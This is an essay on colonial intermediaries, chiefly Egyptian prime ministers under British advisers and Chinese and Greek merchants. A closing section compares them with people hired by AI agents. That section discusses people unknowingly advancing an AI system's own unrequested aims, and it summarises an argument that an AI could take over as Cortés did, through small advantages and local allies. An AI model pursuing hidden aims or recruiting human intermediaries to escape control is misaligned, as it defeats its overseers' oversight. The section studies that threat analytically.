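Goschen put £59 million into a unified debt at 6 per cent, with another 1 per cent a year to pay it off, and £17 million into preference stock at 5 per cent. Together they cost about £5 million a year, more than half of the roughly £9 million the government could hope to collect. At the end of August 1878 the Caisse held only £442,000, with £2.4 million due by 1 November. The government paid the bondholders that autumn by taking £1.26 million from a new loan.

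By early 1882 the Egyptian government was also paying about 1,300 European employees some £370,000 a year. This was about 4 per cent of its revenue, but 8 per cent of what it had left for its own expenses.

Few of these Europeans dealt directly with taxpayers. In 1878 an international Commission of Inquiry asked the inspector-general of Upper Egypt where a peasant could complain about his taxes. He replied that the peasant could not, because the peasant knew that officials acted on "superior order". The Europeans wanted to restrain the ruler who gave such orders, but they also needed people to keep obeying them.

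### Three ministers and one inquiry

The Commission of Inquiry divided Egypt's leading politicians. Some Europeans, especially the French, opposed appointing an Egyptian to it because they doubted that any would dare to displease Ismail. They had reason for this doubt, since in November 1876 Ismail had arrested his own finance minister, who was almost certainly murdered soon afterwards. Riaz Pasha, a Muslim who had risen in the khedive's service, nevertheless became one of the commission's two vice-presidents, and Cromer praises his courage.

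Sharif Pasha, the minister of justice, refused to testify in person because he thought it humiliating, but he offered to answer in writing. The commissioners insisted, fearing that other witnesses would follow his example, and he resigned.

Nubar Pasha, who had negotiated the Mixed Courts, was abroad when the crisis began. Archarouni's *Nubar Pacha un grand serviteur de l'Egypte* dates his resignation and departure to March 1876. In August 1878 he pressed Ismail to accept the commission's report, which demanded that the khedive live on a fixed allowance, govern through responsible ministers and hand over his family's estates. Ismail had offered land that brought in £167,000 a year, hoping to keep a smaller but better area that brought in £224,000, but the commissioners wanted all the estates. Ismail gave in, declaring in a speech Nubar had written for him that Egypt was now part of Europe.

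Nubar then formed a ministry with Riaz at the interior, the British official Sir Rivers Wilson at finance and the Frenchman Ernest de Blignières at public works. He tried to keep the khedive, Ismail, out of cabinet meetings, partly because ministers could hardly discuss Ismail's abuses in front of him.

The historian F. Robert Hunter argues that senior officials like these helped end the khedive's absolute rule. They had become landowners with their own interests, and they gained some independence from Ismail by turning to the Europeans. A review on ValoreBooks' page for *Egypt Under the Khedives, 1805-1879* summarizes his view that "collaborating bureaucrat-landowners" helped subordinate Egypt to Europe, and mentions that key officials defected to the European side.

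Riaz fits this argument best, because he investigated Ismail from inside the government. Nubar also gained independence from Ismail, but by relying on two foreign governments. He was an Armenian Christian who spoke no Arabic, and Cromer admits that foreign support did him some harm in Egypt. Sharif is harder to fit because, although he also wanted to limit the khedive's power, he wanted to do it through a cabinet that answered to an Egyptian assembly. He could resign safely, since each refusal improved his reputation among Egyptians and made him more useful to the next ruler or foreign government that needed a respectable premier.

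### The officers' protest and Ismail's fall

Nubar's ministry tried to save money by putting many army officers on half-pay while it still owed them back pay. The minister of war then summoned about 2,000 of them to Cairo to hand in their weapons and collect part of what they were owed. Another 500 were already there, and the garrison had only 2,600 men, many of whom sympathised with the officers.

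On 18 February 1879 a crowd of officers pulled Nubar and Wilson from their carriages and shut them in the finance ministry. Ismail drove there with the British consul-general and ordered the officers to leave. They left reluctantly, and he called up troops to disperse the crowd outside.

The next day Ismail told the consuls that he would not take responsibility for public order unless he had a share in the government and Nubar left. When they asked Nubar whether he could guarantee order himself, he said he could not and resigned. The foreign support that had made him prime minister had not given him the authority to control a crowd of officers.

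Many people thought Ismail had planned the protest. Cromer found no proof of this, but held him morally responsible because Ismail had openly complained about his ministers to men who had reason to hate them. The day before the protest, Cromer had written that the khedive's influence would almost certainly do harm if nobody put it to good use. He objected to Nubar's policy on practical grounds, since Europeans could depose Ismail or work with him, but could not leave him on the throne and expect Egyptians to ignore him.

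Britain and France next made Ismail's son Tewfik prime minister and gave the two European ministers a veto. This arrangement lasted less than a month. In April Ismail dismissed the Europeans and asked Sharif to form an Egyptian cabinet, which denied that the country was bankrupt and proposed to manage the debt payments itself. Rich landowners, whose light taxes the Europeans had wanted to raise, were among its supporters. Cromer calls this a "flimsy travesty of free institutions", with some justification, since Ismail had shown little interest in free institutions before. But landowners who didn't want to pay more tax could also sincerely object to foreigners making the decision.

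The powers persuaded the sultan to depose Ismail in June but did not send European ministers back into the cabinet. Hansard records a dispatch in which Waddington, the French foreign minister, promised to make de Blignières understand that this system "could not be resumed".

### Riaz and the controllers

Tewfik succeeded his father, and in September 1879 he made Riaz prime minister. Cromer and de Blignières became the new controllers. They had no vote in the cabinet, but the Egyptian government could not dismiss them without their own governments' consent. Cromer decided that the controllers should "pull the strings behind the scenes" and let the Egyptian ministers appear to govern.

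To do this they had to win the ministers' trust. When a British syndicate offered to buy the Egyptian railways, the ministers expected Cromer to support his countrymen. He told them the decision was theirs, and they promptly refused to sell. He says he never had serious difficulty afterwards getting them to take his advice. On another occasion he settled a large claim by the contractors for Alexandria harbour and brought Riaz the agreement two hours before they had to catch a train. Riaz signed it without reading it because Cromer said he was satisfied.

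Riaz gained from this partnership. The controllers advised him to pay officials before bondholders, and in November 1879 the government paid 4 per cent on the unified debt instead of 6. It abolished the poll tax and 24 petty taxes, and told each taxpayer how much he owed and when to pay. Without the controllers' support, the government would probably have found it harder to resist the creditors.

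The Law of Liquidation of July 1880 confirmed the lower rate of interest. Cromer says it still mortgaged 66 per cent of the revenue to the bondholders, which he thought too much. But the law allowed the government 4.52 million Egyptian pounds for its expenses out of an expected 8.36 million, which would leave only 46 per cent for the creditors. Cromer's figure may include all the taxes pledged as security, even where they would bring in more than the interest.

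Nobody made a similar effort with the army. Its Egyptian officers resented the Turks and Circassians who held the best posts, and in January 1881 some of them, including Colonel Ahmed Arabi, petitioned to have the minister of war removed. Riaz, who left military matters to Khedive Tewfik, delayed for a fortnight. The palace hinted that the delay cast doubt on his loyalty. He then called a cabinet meeting without the controllers, and the ministers decided to arrest the colonels. On 1 February the colonels' soldiers broke into the court and freed them, and Tewfik dismissed the minister of war.

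The colonels still feared that Tewfik would have them killed. On 9 September Arabi brought 2,500 men and 18 guns to the square in front of the Abdin Palace and demanded a new ministry, a parliament and an army of 18,000. Sir Auckland Colvin, Cromer's successor as controller, stood beside Tewfik and urged him to order Arabi to give up his sword. Tewfik replied that they were "between four fires", and agreed to dismiss Riaz. The controllers could help Riaz manage the finances better, but they could only give advice during a mutiny.

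### The chamber and the budget

The officers accepted Sharif as the new prime minister, but he did not want to take office as their nominee. He agreed only after members of the Chamber of Notables, an assembly Ismail had created in 1866, personally guaranteed the army's obedience. He also told Tewfik that the controllers had helped restore the finances and should stay. For a few months he had the support of both the notables and the foreign powers, which neither Nubar nor Riaz had managed.

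The chamber met in December 1881 and asked for the right to vote on the budget. It wanted to decide how the government spent everything except the tribute to the sultan and the taxes pledged to the debt, so the bondholders' legal rights were safe.

The controllers' influence over the unpledged revenue depended on a small cabinet. They could persuade five or six ministers in private, but a chamber could reject what the ministers had agreed to. It could also cut the salaries of European officials, many of whom the government paid from this revenue. Britain looked for a compromise, but France objected, and the two governments told their consuls-general to oppose the chamber.

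Britain and France had already made Sharif's position worse by delivering a joint note on 8 January 1882 that promised to support Tewfik against threats to his authority. Egyptians read it as a threat of intervention, and the notables drew closer to the army. Sharif could not keep the support of both the chamber and the two powers, who opposed the chamber's demand. He resigned at the beginning of February, and Arabi became minister of war in the next cabinet.

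In May the powers tried to bring Sharif back. Hansard records a question in the House of Commons that cited instructions to the British and French consuls to obtain Arabi's departure and Sharif's appointment "if circumstances still admit the possibility". The ministers resigned, but pressure from the army soon forced Tewfik to reinstate Arabi. In June a riot at Alexandria killed about 50 Europeans and many more Egyptians. The British fleet bombarded the city on 11 July, after the French refused to take part, and a British army defeated Arabi at Tel el-Kebir on 13 September.

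These events resemble the collapse of collaboration in Robinson's theory. The historian Alexander Schölch objected that British officials had exaggerated the disorder before the bombardment and that the Egyptian administration was still working. If he was right, the ministers of 1882 could still govern Egypt but would no longer do so on the controllers' terms. The budget dispute supports him, since the chamber had left the creditors' share alone. The events of September 1881 and May 1882 support Robinson, because a khedive who could not choose his own cabinet was of little use to Britain as an intermediary.

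### Ministers must follow advice or resign

Britain abolished the joint control with France after the war and kept its troops in Egypt. The new system left Egyptians in the public posts. *Europe and Africa* explains that Lord Dufferin, whom London sent to reorganise the country, provided European advisers in every branch of the administration. The advisers had no formal place in Egyptian law and answered to the British consul-general.

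Sharif, who had returned as prime minister in August 1882, seems at first to have expected some freedom. In 1883 he suggested further reducing the number of British troops. The British government approved Cromer's recommendations on this, and a dispatch from him in The Gazette left the "main responsibility" for order to the Egyptian government.

Then, in November, rebels in the Sudan destroyed an Egyptian army under William Hicks, a British officer in Egyptian service. Egypt had ruled the Sudan for some sixty years, and Sharif refused to give it up, arguing that the sultan had forbidden the khedive to surrender territory. The Spectator reports that Lord Granville, the foreign secretary, told Parliament that Britain had always opposed keeping the Sudan. He said that until Hicks's defeat, Britain had not felt able to insist on a ministry that would withdraw.

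On 4 January 1884 Granville sent Cromer a general rule that ministers and provincial governors had to follow British policy on important questions or "cease to hold their offices" (Hansard, 1903). *British impose advisor on Egyptian government* (History Weblog, 2018) quotes his justification, that responsibility rested on England "for a time". Sharif resigned within days. In 1903 the British government told Parliament that the policy had not changed.

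Rumours spread in Cairo that the khedive would have to appoint a cabinet of only British subjects, according to a telegram in the Manawatu Standard's *Affairs in Egypt*. Britain had good reasons not to want one, since other powers would have objected and Egyptians would have blamed the occupiers for every tax. Nubar agreed to replace Sharif and accept the withdrawal. His ministry included no Europeans, according to a later telegram in the same newspaper.

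The arrangement nearly broke down within three months. Clifford Lloyd, a British official, had become under-secretary at the interior ministry, and Nubar complained that Lloyd reduced him to nothing. In April Nubar offered to resign because, according to The Spectator's *News of the Week*, he would not answer for acts on which nobody had consulted him. The report adds that people in Cairo generally believed he could no longer bear being hated for deferring to foreigners. Cromer settled the quarrel by having Lloyd consult Nubar more often, but The Spectator predicted that it would recur. Lloyd left Egypt later that year. A premier could therefore still defeat a British official if Cromer thought the premier harder to replace.

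The advisers' formal powers varied. The financial adviser sat in the cabinet without a vote, like the old controllers, but the ministers could take no financial decision without his consent. British engineers ran irrigation from inside the public works ministry. The justice ministry got a permanent judicial adviser in 1891, and the interior ministry got an adviser in 1894. When a minister resisted his adviser, the adviser could go to Cromer, who could speak to the premier or the khedive. If they held out, Cromer could ask London to apply Granville's rule.

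| Prime minister | In office | How he left |
|---|---|---|
| Sharif | August 1882–January 1884 | Resigned over the Sudan |
| Nubar | January 1884–June 1888 | Dismissed by Tewfik |
| Riaz | June 1888–May 1891 | Resigned after a dispute over British control of the courts |
| Mustafa Fahmi | May 1891–January 1893 | Dismissed by Abbas II |
| Husayn Fakhri | January 1893 | Removed under British pressure after three days |
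| Riaz | January 1893–April 1894 | Resigned after the khedive quarrelled with British officers |
| Nubar | April 1894–November 1895 | Retired in poor health |
| Mustafa Fahmi | November 1895–November 1908 | Resigned, after Cromer had left Egypt |

In Padró i Miquel and Yared's model, a patron that can easily replace its intermediary punishes him only by dismissal. Britain could dismiss a prime minister but had few replacements. In the table, five men fill eight terms, and both Nubar and Riaz returned to office after quarrelling with British officials. A prime minister had to be acceptable to Cromer, tolerable to the khedive and important enough that other Egyptians would obey him.

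Mustafa Fahmi solved this problem for Cromer by rarely opposing him. He was a wealthy former army officer of Turkish descent who had served in several cabinets, including the one with Arabi in 1882. He governed continuously for 13 years from 1895, about as long as the other four men in the table combined.

### The khedive's refusal in 1893

Abbas II became khedive in January 1892, at 17, and soon resented how little he had to do. A year later, while Fahmi was ill, Abbas sent an official to ask him to resign. Fahmi is said to have replied that the khedive should consult Cromer first. Abbas dismissed him on 15 January and appointed Husayn Fakhri, a former minister of justice who had opposed the British judicial adviser.

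Granville's rule required ministers who refused advice to leave office, but it did not require the khedive to get permission before replacing a minister who had accepted it. Cromer therefore asked London for support, and Lord Rosebery, the foreign secretary, answered that Britain expected Abbas to consult it on such an important change. Cromer also suggested using troops to take over several ministries, but the government in London thought this too violent.

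The two sides agreed on Riaz within three days. Abbas dropped Fakhri but did not have to take Fahmi back. A press report in Papers Past says that Abbas apologised, and that the British accepted several anti-English ministers because they considered Riaz a strong supporter. It adds that France and Russia denied involvement in the dismissal, so Abbas could not expect another power to help him. Abbas promised to follow British advice on important questions, and Britain reinforced its garrison.

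Riaz supported the British less reliably than they had hoped. He sympathised with Abbas, who became popular for standing up to Cromer. In January 1894 Abbas criticised the army's British officers during a visit to the southern frontier. Kitchener, the army's commander, offered to resign, and Cromer made Abbas publish an order praising the troops. Riaz's ministry fell in April.

Britain thus handled the refusal by rejecting the khedive's candidate and letting him appoint a third man to save face. Soldiers were available throughout, but they did not have to fire on a palace. The method depended on finding a third candidate, and it did Britain some political harm each time because Egyptians could see who had made the final decision.

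### Cromer's defence and its critics

Cromer's best argument for his system was its results. Under the occupation, the government stopped officials from using the *courbash*, a hide whip, to collect taxes, and largely ended forced labour on the canals. It repaired the irrigation works, reduced some taxes and ran budget surpluses after 1888. He thought British advisers had made these reforms possible and Egyptian ministers made them acceptable to a Muslim population.

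Poor farmers gained a lot from some of the reforms, but the reforms do not show that Egypt needed an occupation. Several had begun under Riaz in 1879–81, when there were no British troops in the country. Cromer himself quotes an observer who wrote in 1884 that Riaz's ministry was the best administration Egypt had ever had. In 1880 British consuls reported that village moneylenders had halved their interest rates and that some land had doubled in value. The consuls may have been too pleased with a system their own government had set up. Their reports still suggest that advice without soldiers could achieve a good deal, though Cromer could answer that the arrangement had lasted only two years.

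Cromer's critics also asked what the debt had been for. Lutsky's Marxist *Modern History of the Arab Countries* (1969) titles its chapter on the loans "The Financial Enslavement of Egypt" and describes their terms as outrageous. Cromer's own evidence often supports this. The Commission of Inquiry found that the government had given a bank £230,000 in 6 per cent stock to settle a debt of £72,000, which meant paying about 19 per cent a year on the money it owed. Cromer blamed Ismail's extravagance and the adventurers around him, and cut the interest, but he did not conclude that Egyptians could refuse to pay for deals they had never agreed to.

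Egyptian critics cared at least as much about who governed. Muhammad Abduh, a religious scholar exiled after the revolt, told a London newspaper in 1884 that British sympathy for Egypt was like a wolf's for a lamb it meant to eat. He later returned and worked with Cromer on legal and religious reform, so he did not object to every form of cooperation. Mustafa Kamil, the leading nationalist of the next generation, demanded that the British leave and saw the ministers as their tools.

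In *Egypt and Cromer* (1968), the historian Afaf Lutfi al-Sayyid Marsot similarly criticised Cromer for saying that he was preparing Egyptians for self-government while preferring ministers who did not argue. An official who watched Sharif resign and Fahmi stay for 13 years could see that compliance kept ministers in office. Cromer then used the shortage of capable ministers to justify keeping the advisers, although his own choices had helped cause it.

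Fahmi's compliance probably prevented repeated crises like that of 1893, and Sharif's independence probably would not have saved the Sudan. But a minister who always agreed could not reliably warn Cromer about what other Egyptians would accept, which was one of the main reasons for having Egyptian ministers. Cromer seems to have noticed this problem late. In 1906 he supported a more independent man, Saad Zaghlul, for minister of education. Zaghlul was Fahmi's son-in-law, and in 1919 he became the leader of the movement against British rule.

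## When intermediaries turned against their foreign patrons

Few intermediaries openly opposed their patron, as Saad Zaghlul did after serving as Cromer's minister of education. Many kept their posts and used them for their own ends. Others stopped serving but stayed on friendly terms with the patron. Foreign officials tended to call all three responses disloyal, but different conditions favoured each.

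| What the intermediary does | What makes it easier | What the patron can do |
|---|---|---|
| Uses his post for his own ends | Skills and contacts the patron lacks, and work the patron cannot see | Inspect, change the terms or put up with it |
| Stops serving | A rising local cost, and an income of his own | Offer more, replace him or threaten him |
| Joins open opposition | A large following, or a rival patron who can protect him | Use force or negotiate |

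Under the earlier inequality, an intermediary who exploits his post has no reason to leave, because staying is worth more to him than his best alternative. One who resigns has usually found that serving now does too much harm to his standing among his own people. Open opposition is riskier than resignation, since the patron may try to punish him for it.

### Zaghlul and the canal

Zaghlul had lost his government job for supporting Arabi in 1882, but he then did well as a lawyer and judge, so he could earn a living without British favour. *Saad Zaghloul Pro- or Anti-Concession Extension of the Suez Canal 1909-1910* (Maher, 2017) describes him at this time as a moderate who hoped to reach self-government gradually by working with the occupiers. He asserted himself against the British adviser in his ministry. But he also opposed making Arabic the language of teaching in government schools, and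 the nationalist leader Mustafa Kamil called Zaghlul a servant of his father-in-law's policies.

In 1909 the Suez Canal Company offered Egypt four million Egyptian pounds and a share of its revenue to extend its concession from 1968 to 2008. Sir Eldon Gorst, Cromer's successor, wanted to accept. Zaghlul opposed the plan in cabinet and refused to defend it before the General Assembly, an advisory body of notables. In April 1910, by then minister of justice, he made a long speech there supporting the plan. According to his diaries, he had agreed to speak only if Gorst let the Assembly's vote decide the matter. The Assembly rejected the plan, with only the ministers and one other member in favour.

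If the diaries are right, Zaghlul did what Britain asked and used the occasion to win real power for an Egyptian assembly. Maher notes that the diaries contradict themselves about whether the khedive wanted him to speak. The *Egyptian Gazette* thought he hoped to become prime minister. Either motive would have produced the same speech, so the British could not have told from it whose side he was on.

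He resigned in 1912 after a quarrel with the khedive, won election to the new Legislative Assembly and became its deputy speaker. He could now claim to speak for voters, which no minister could do.

### The killing of Boutros Ghali

On 20 February 1910 Ibrahim Wardani, a 25-year-old chemist, shot Boutros Ghali outside the foreign ministry. Ghali, the prime minister who had negotiated the canal plan with Gorst, died before the vote. The Otago Witness' *Murderer on Trial* (1910) lists Wardani's reasons. Ghali had signed the 1899 agreement that gave Britain a share in ruling the Sudan, revived a law restricting the press and supported the canal plan. He had also presided over the Dinshaway trial of 1906, which followed a fight between villagers and British officers who were shooting pigeons. One officer died, and the court sentenced four villagers to death and others to prison or flogging.

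Ghali had some defence on most of these points. Gömöri, in *Boutros Ghali Pasha*, notes that Britain might otherwise have annexed the Sudan outright. Ghali presided at Dinshaway only because the minister of justice was on holiday, and he had opposed the press law until the khedive persuaded him otherwise. A nephew recalled him saying that the harsh sentences had saved the khedive from deposition. A British official praised him for knowing when to signal "that resistance is useless". He may have thought he was getting the best terms available each time, but the public saw only what he had signed and that he had presided at the trial.

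Gömöri concludes that Ghali brought about his own death by identifying with the British. This puts too much responsibility on the victim, because other men did similar things and lived. Zaghlul's brother Ahmad Fathi was one of the judges at Dinshaway, and Zaghlul himself defended the canal plan six weeks after the murder.

Wardani denied a religious motive, but some of the press had objected to a Coptic prime minister, and relations between Copts and Muslims worsened after the killing. Ghali's son Wasif later joined Zaghlul's movement and became foreign minister.

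### Ministers who would not serve

Britain made Egypt a protectorate in 1914. On 13 November 1918, two days after the armistice, Zaghlul and two colleagues asked the high commissioner, Sir Reginald Wingate, to let them put Egypt's case in London. The prime minister, Husayn Rushdi, then proposed to go himself, with his fellow minister Adli Yakan. According to a newspaper account on Papers Past, he would have lost his compatriots' esteem if he had shown no programme of his own. The British government told him to wait until March. He resigned, in a letter worded so that any successor would risk unpopularity.

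Wingate sent Sir William Brunyate, the official who wanted to merge the Mixed and National Courts, to talk to the ministers. He reported the results in a telegram of 18 December, now in the British Library's *Correspondence with A J Balfour, Sir R Wingate, Lord Allenby, Lord Milner* (1918). Adli accepted the protectorate but wanted to know what rights Egypt would have under it. Another minister, Abd al-Khaliq Sarwat, condemned the nationalists and advised Britain to depose the sultan, as Egypt's ruler was now called. But he would not serve without his colleagues and admitted that social opinion had influenced him.

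Wingate said these men remained Britain's friends but refused to act with it, and he blamed their lack of "moral courage". His telegram also suggests a simpler explanation, which is that serving would have made them unpopular and Britain had offered them nothing they could show to other Egyptians. In another British Library telegram, Adli complained that even Indian agitators were getting a hearing in England.

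Sarwat also told Brunyate that the nationalists demanded full independence because they feared Zaghlul would otherwise desert them and make his own terms. Zaghlul's past cooperation may thus have made the movement less willing to compromise. But Sarwat was not a neutral witness, and Brunyate would have liked to hear that the nationalists did not trust their leader.

When Britain did suggest a date for a visit, the ministers would go only if Zaghlul could go too, according to the British Library's *Report of the Special Mission to Egypt under Lord Milner*. The same file contains an admission that Britain should have encouraged them to come when they first proposed it. If the ministers had gone to London without Zaghlul in 1918, they might have brought back modest concessions, but by March 1919 no Egyptian politician would form a government without his approval.

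### The revolt and the strike

On 9 March Britain deported Zaghlul and three associates to Malta. Students demonstrated in Cairo, and by 18 March four provinces of the Nile Delta were in open revolt. Rebels cut the railways and telegraphs and killed British soldiers and civilians. The army restored the main lines by 26 March. Lord Milner's mission, which later investigated the revolt, found that all classes and creeds, including the Copts, had sympathised with it. It also found that Zaghlul's more cautious colleagues had soon lost control of what they had started.

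Nearly all the Egyptian officials in the Cairo ministries went on strike on 2 April. The Spectator (1919), while complaining about British officials, called a bureaucratic strike an "amusing novelty", but the authorities in Cairo took it more seriously. Field Marshal Allenby, who had replaced Wingate, released Zaghlul on 7 April, and Rushdi agreed to form another cabinet. Rushdi could not persuade the strikers to return and resigned again on 22 April. The government explained to the Commons that the cabinet had "lost authority" (Hansard, 1919).

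Allenby then announced that he would dismiss every official who did not return to work at once, and the strike ended the next day. Most officials presumably depended on their salaries. Dismissal was no threat to a wealthy landowner like Adli, who had already resigned, so Britain could not use the same method to form a cabinet.

A British memorandum in the British Library's *Printed papers on the political situation and military policy in Egypt* (1923) concludes that the government could not function without some cooperation from Egyptian officials of every rank. The strike is only partial evidence for this, because it hardly affected the provinces and British soldiers kept essential services going for three weeks. The writer also thought that harsher measures in late March might have suppressed the nationalists for a time. Even if they had, Britain would still have needed Egyptian officials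 afterwards.

### Nobody to sign a treaty

Mohamed Said became prime minister in May. According to the same British Library memorandum, nationalists attacked him for not preventing the Milner mission, so he opposed it, partly to deflect their criticism. He resigned in November, just before the mission arrived. His successor, Yusuf Wahba, was a Copt. In December a student threw bombs at Wahba's car but did not hurt him. The student was also a Copt, and a Copt reportedly carried out the attack because one by a Muslim might have set the two communities against each other.

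Milner decided that Britain had to negotiate, but talks with Zaghlul in 1920 and with Adli in 1921 both failed. In November 1921 four British advisers to Egyptian ministries warned London that no ministry would be possible without real concessions. In their memorandum, which is in the British Library's *Typescript and printed cabinet papers and parliamentary papers on events in Egypt* (1921), they recalled the strike and pointed out that nearly all British officials only advised, inspected or did technical work. They had reason to sound alarmed because they were trying to change London's policy, but they were also making an admission that officials seldom volunteer, that they could do little themselves.

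In a December telegram excerpted in British Library papers, Allenby told London that no Egyptian, whatever his private opinions, could sign an agreement for less than complete independence. He then deported Zaghlul a second time. Sarwat was willing to become prime minister but, according to another British Library telegram, wanted to wait three weeks or a month while Britain took firm measures. That would let him benefit from Zaghlul's absence without having ordered it. On 25 January Allenby was still reporting that "no ministry exists".

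On 28 February 1922 Britain declared Egypt independent without a treaty. It kept its troops in the country and reserved imperial communications, defence, the protection of foreigners and minorities, and the Sudan for later agreement. Papers Past's *Sarwat's Appeal* reports that Sarwat formed a cabinet the next day and said this had been impossible under the old policy.

Robinson's theory allows for withdrawal or direct rule, but Britain found a course between them by asking for less. Sarwat no longer had to sign away independence, so serving did him less political harm at home, and Britain kept what it cared about most. Zaghlul's opposition mattered even to ministers who disliked him, because it made every offer short of independence too dangerous to accept.

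### Merchants in the Filiki Eteria

Greek merchants who plotted revolt a century earlier turned against the sultan rather than a foreign patron. Three of them founded the Filiki Eteria, or "Society of Friends", in Odessa in 1814 to end Ottoman rule. The historian George Frangos found that about half of the members whose occupations are known were merchants. Merchants could write letters and travel between ports without attracting much attention, and they already knew people they could trust with money.

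Some of the Greeks who served as Russian consuls also joined, including Ioannis Vlassopoulos at Patras. They used their Russian posts for their own cause, though they may have thought that Russia approved, since the society's recruiters falsely hinted that the tsar, Alexander I, was behind it. When Alexander Ypsilantis, a Greek general in Russian service, invaded Moldavia for the society in 1821, the tsar disowned him. Russia's Greek agents and officers had brought the country close to a war that the tsar did not want.

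Wealthy merchants risked more by joining. The society struggled to recruit rich men in its early years, although Panagiotis Sekeris, a wealthy Constantinople merchant, later gave it much of his fortune. Most Ottoman Greeks, merchants included, never joined.

### Boycotts and bargains in Shanghai

In 1905 merchants in Shanghai used a boycott to put pressure on the United States, which wanted to renew a treaty that excluded Chinese labourers. American immigration officers also mistreated Chinese merchants and students. On 10 May the Shanghai Chamber of Commerce gave the American government two months to change its policy, and the boycott of American goods began on 20 July.

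The leading campaigner, Zeng Shaoqing, traded mainly with Southeast Asia, so the boycott cost him little. Dealers in American cloth, flour and kerosene had ordered their goods months ahead and wanted to sell their stock. Students and many smaller traders wanted people to stop using American goods immediately. By the autumn the boycott was fading in Shanghai, although it continued in Canton into 1906. President Roosevelt told officials to treat Chinese merchants and students better, but exclusion remained.

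The boycott is a rough test of Mao's theory. How much American stock a merchant held seems to have predicted his position better than whether he dealt with foreigners in general. A merchant who gave up American cloth could still sell British cloth, so he could oppose one foreign country without giving up foreign trade.

Yu Xiaqing had a similar freedom. He came from near Ningbo and worked as a comprador for a German firm, then the Russo-Chinese Bank, then a Dutch bank. The portrait *Yu Xiaqing* (1915) on Virtual Shanghai has the keywords "official", "merchant" and "compradore". He most often had to face British authorities, because British residents dominated the Municipal Council, which governed the International Settlement. He could therefore quarrel with the council without angering his employer.

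In December 1905 a dispute between the British assessor and the Chinese magistrate at the Mixed Court led to a riot and a strike by shopkeepers. Yu helped persuade the shops to reopen. The council and the Chinese merchants each found him useful because the other listened to him. He also started banks and shipping companies, so by the 1920s his work as a comprador was only a small part of his business interests.

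Yu was president of the chamber on 30 May 1925, when Settlement police under a British officer fired on demonstrators and killed about a dozen. Shops and factories closed. A federation of unions, students and small shopkeepers put forward 17 demands. Yu's chamber reduced them to 13, leaving out the withdrawal of foreign troops and softening others, and the shops reopened in late June. The chamber collected money for workers who stayed on strike, but in July the council cut off electricity to Chinese factories, which gave their owners more reason to want the strike to end. Yu was bargaining with the foreign authorities while trying to limit what the unions could demand.

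Yu went to see Chiang Kai-shek in March 1927. Chiang's Nationalist army had just reached Shanghai, where armed unions led by communists had taken over the Chinese districts. Yu had known Chiang for years and helped organise a new merchants' federation to support him. Bankers and merchants advanced Chiang three million yuan in early April. On 12 April his soldiers and allied gangsters attacked the unions and killed hundreds of people.

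Yu had gained a Chinese patron in Chiang, who might recover China's rights from the foreigners and would certainly suppress the communists. But Yu's fellow merchants soon found that they had little control over Chiang. His officials forced them to buy government bonds and arrested some who would not pay. These merchants were in danger because they were visibly rich, whereas Xu Run and Zheng Guanying had suffered from debts.

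### The Ottoman boycotts of 1908–14

Boycotts in the Ottoman Empire also began as protests against a foreign state. When Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia in October 1908, port workers refused to unload its ships and people stopped buying Austrian fezzes. Christians and Jews took part as well as Muslims. The boycott ended in early 1909, after Austria-Hungary agreed to pay compensation.

Y. Doğan Çetinkaya's *The Young Turks and the Boycott Movement* (2014) traces how the targets of Ottoman boycotts changed. From 1909 the organisers boycotted Greece over its claim to Crete. The boycott officially applied only to Greek nationals, but Ottoman Greeks also lost business, and some had to prove they were Ottoman subjects. By 1913–14 campaigners were telling Muslims to buy from Muslims and avoid shops owned by Ottoman Greeks and Armenians.

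The boycott targeted shopkeepers for their religion, whether or not they had foreign privileges. Even a baker who had never held a berat, and so had none to give up, was a target. Some Muslim traders stood to gain his customers, and activists close to the ruling Committee of Union and Progress saw the boycott as a way to build a Muslim economy.

In the spring of 1914, armed bands and officials drove well over 100,000 Greeks from Thrace and the Aegean coast. The organisers targeted whole communities, including children, and most of the victims had never dealt with foreign consuls, so such dealings do not explain the violence.

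### What the records leave out

Historians know so much about Rushdi's resignation because it caused a crisis, and Wingate had to telegraph London to explain why he had no ministers. Mustafa Fahmi's 13 years in office required few such telegrams. An Egyptian clerk who disliked the British and delayed a file for a week had good reason to leave no record of it.

An invented example shows how much uneven records could exaggerate the share of intermediaries who broke with their patrons. Suppose that of 1,000 intermediaries, 20 break openly with their patron, 300 quietly evade his orders and 680 serve as he wishes. If the archives describe every open break but only one in ten of the evaders and one in 20 of the loyal men, a historian will find 84 cases. The 20 open breaks would make up 24 per cent of those cases but only 2 per cent of all 1,000 intermediaries.

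Later politics can distort the records too. After Greek independence, men benefited from saying they had belonged to the Filiki Eteria, and after 1922 few Egyptians would have boasted of working through the strike. Payrolls and attendance books are less vulnerable to this than memoirs because clerks compiled them before anyone knew which side would win. They could show who stayed at work in April 1919, but not how hard those people worked.

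## Do people who act for AI systems resemble compradors and protégés?

An Egyptian clerk in 1919 at least knew which government paid him. AI agents, which are programs that can use websites and other software to carry out a job with little supervision, have begun to hire people for small tasks, and these people often cannot tell whether a person or a program has hired them. They look a little like the intermediaries of informal empire, but the comparison can make three different claims:

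1. Local elites serve AI companies, much as compradors served Jardine, Matheson.
2. Some people knowingly advance an AI system's own aims.
3. Some people advance an AI system's own aims without knowing it, perhaps because each sees only a small part of the work.

A minister who offers a foreign AI company cheap land for a data centre fits the claim about companies, regardless of what the company's software does. The claims about an AI system's own aims need more evidence, because they are true only if the system pursues something that neither its developer nor its user asked for.

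In The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung*, the historian Quinn Slobodian uses the word "comprador" for the local middlemen through whom empires worked. He thinks that critics who call technology companies empires overlook these middlemen and see only colonisers and victims. The powerful figures in his essay are company owners such as Mark Zuckerberg and Larry Ellison. He names no present-day compradors and turns instead to ordinary users, whom he calls "digital creoles" because many of them also profit from technology shares through their pensions. The essay therefore makes only a loose claim about companies. It treats AI as a product they sell and never suggests that an AI system has aims that people could serve.

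### Arguments from conquest and from dependence

Daniel Kokotajlo, later known for his AI forecasts, compared AI takeover to colonial conquest in a 2020 post, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque around the Indian Ocean each seized rich territory with a small force. Kokotajlo concluded that a small group can sometimes do this with only moderately better technology and cunning, so an AI system might not need an overwhelming advantage either.

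Local allies did much of the fighting in Mexico, where tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs joined Cortés's few hundred Spaniards. The allies knew whom they were helping and had their own reasons for doing so. Smallpox also weakened the Aztecs, so it is hard to say how much cunning and alliances achieved. The conquerors went on to govern Mexico, so the conquest is a poor guide to informal empire.

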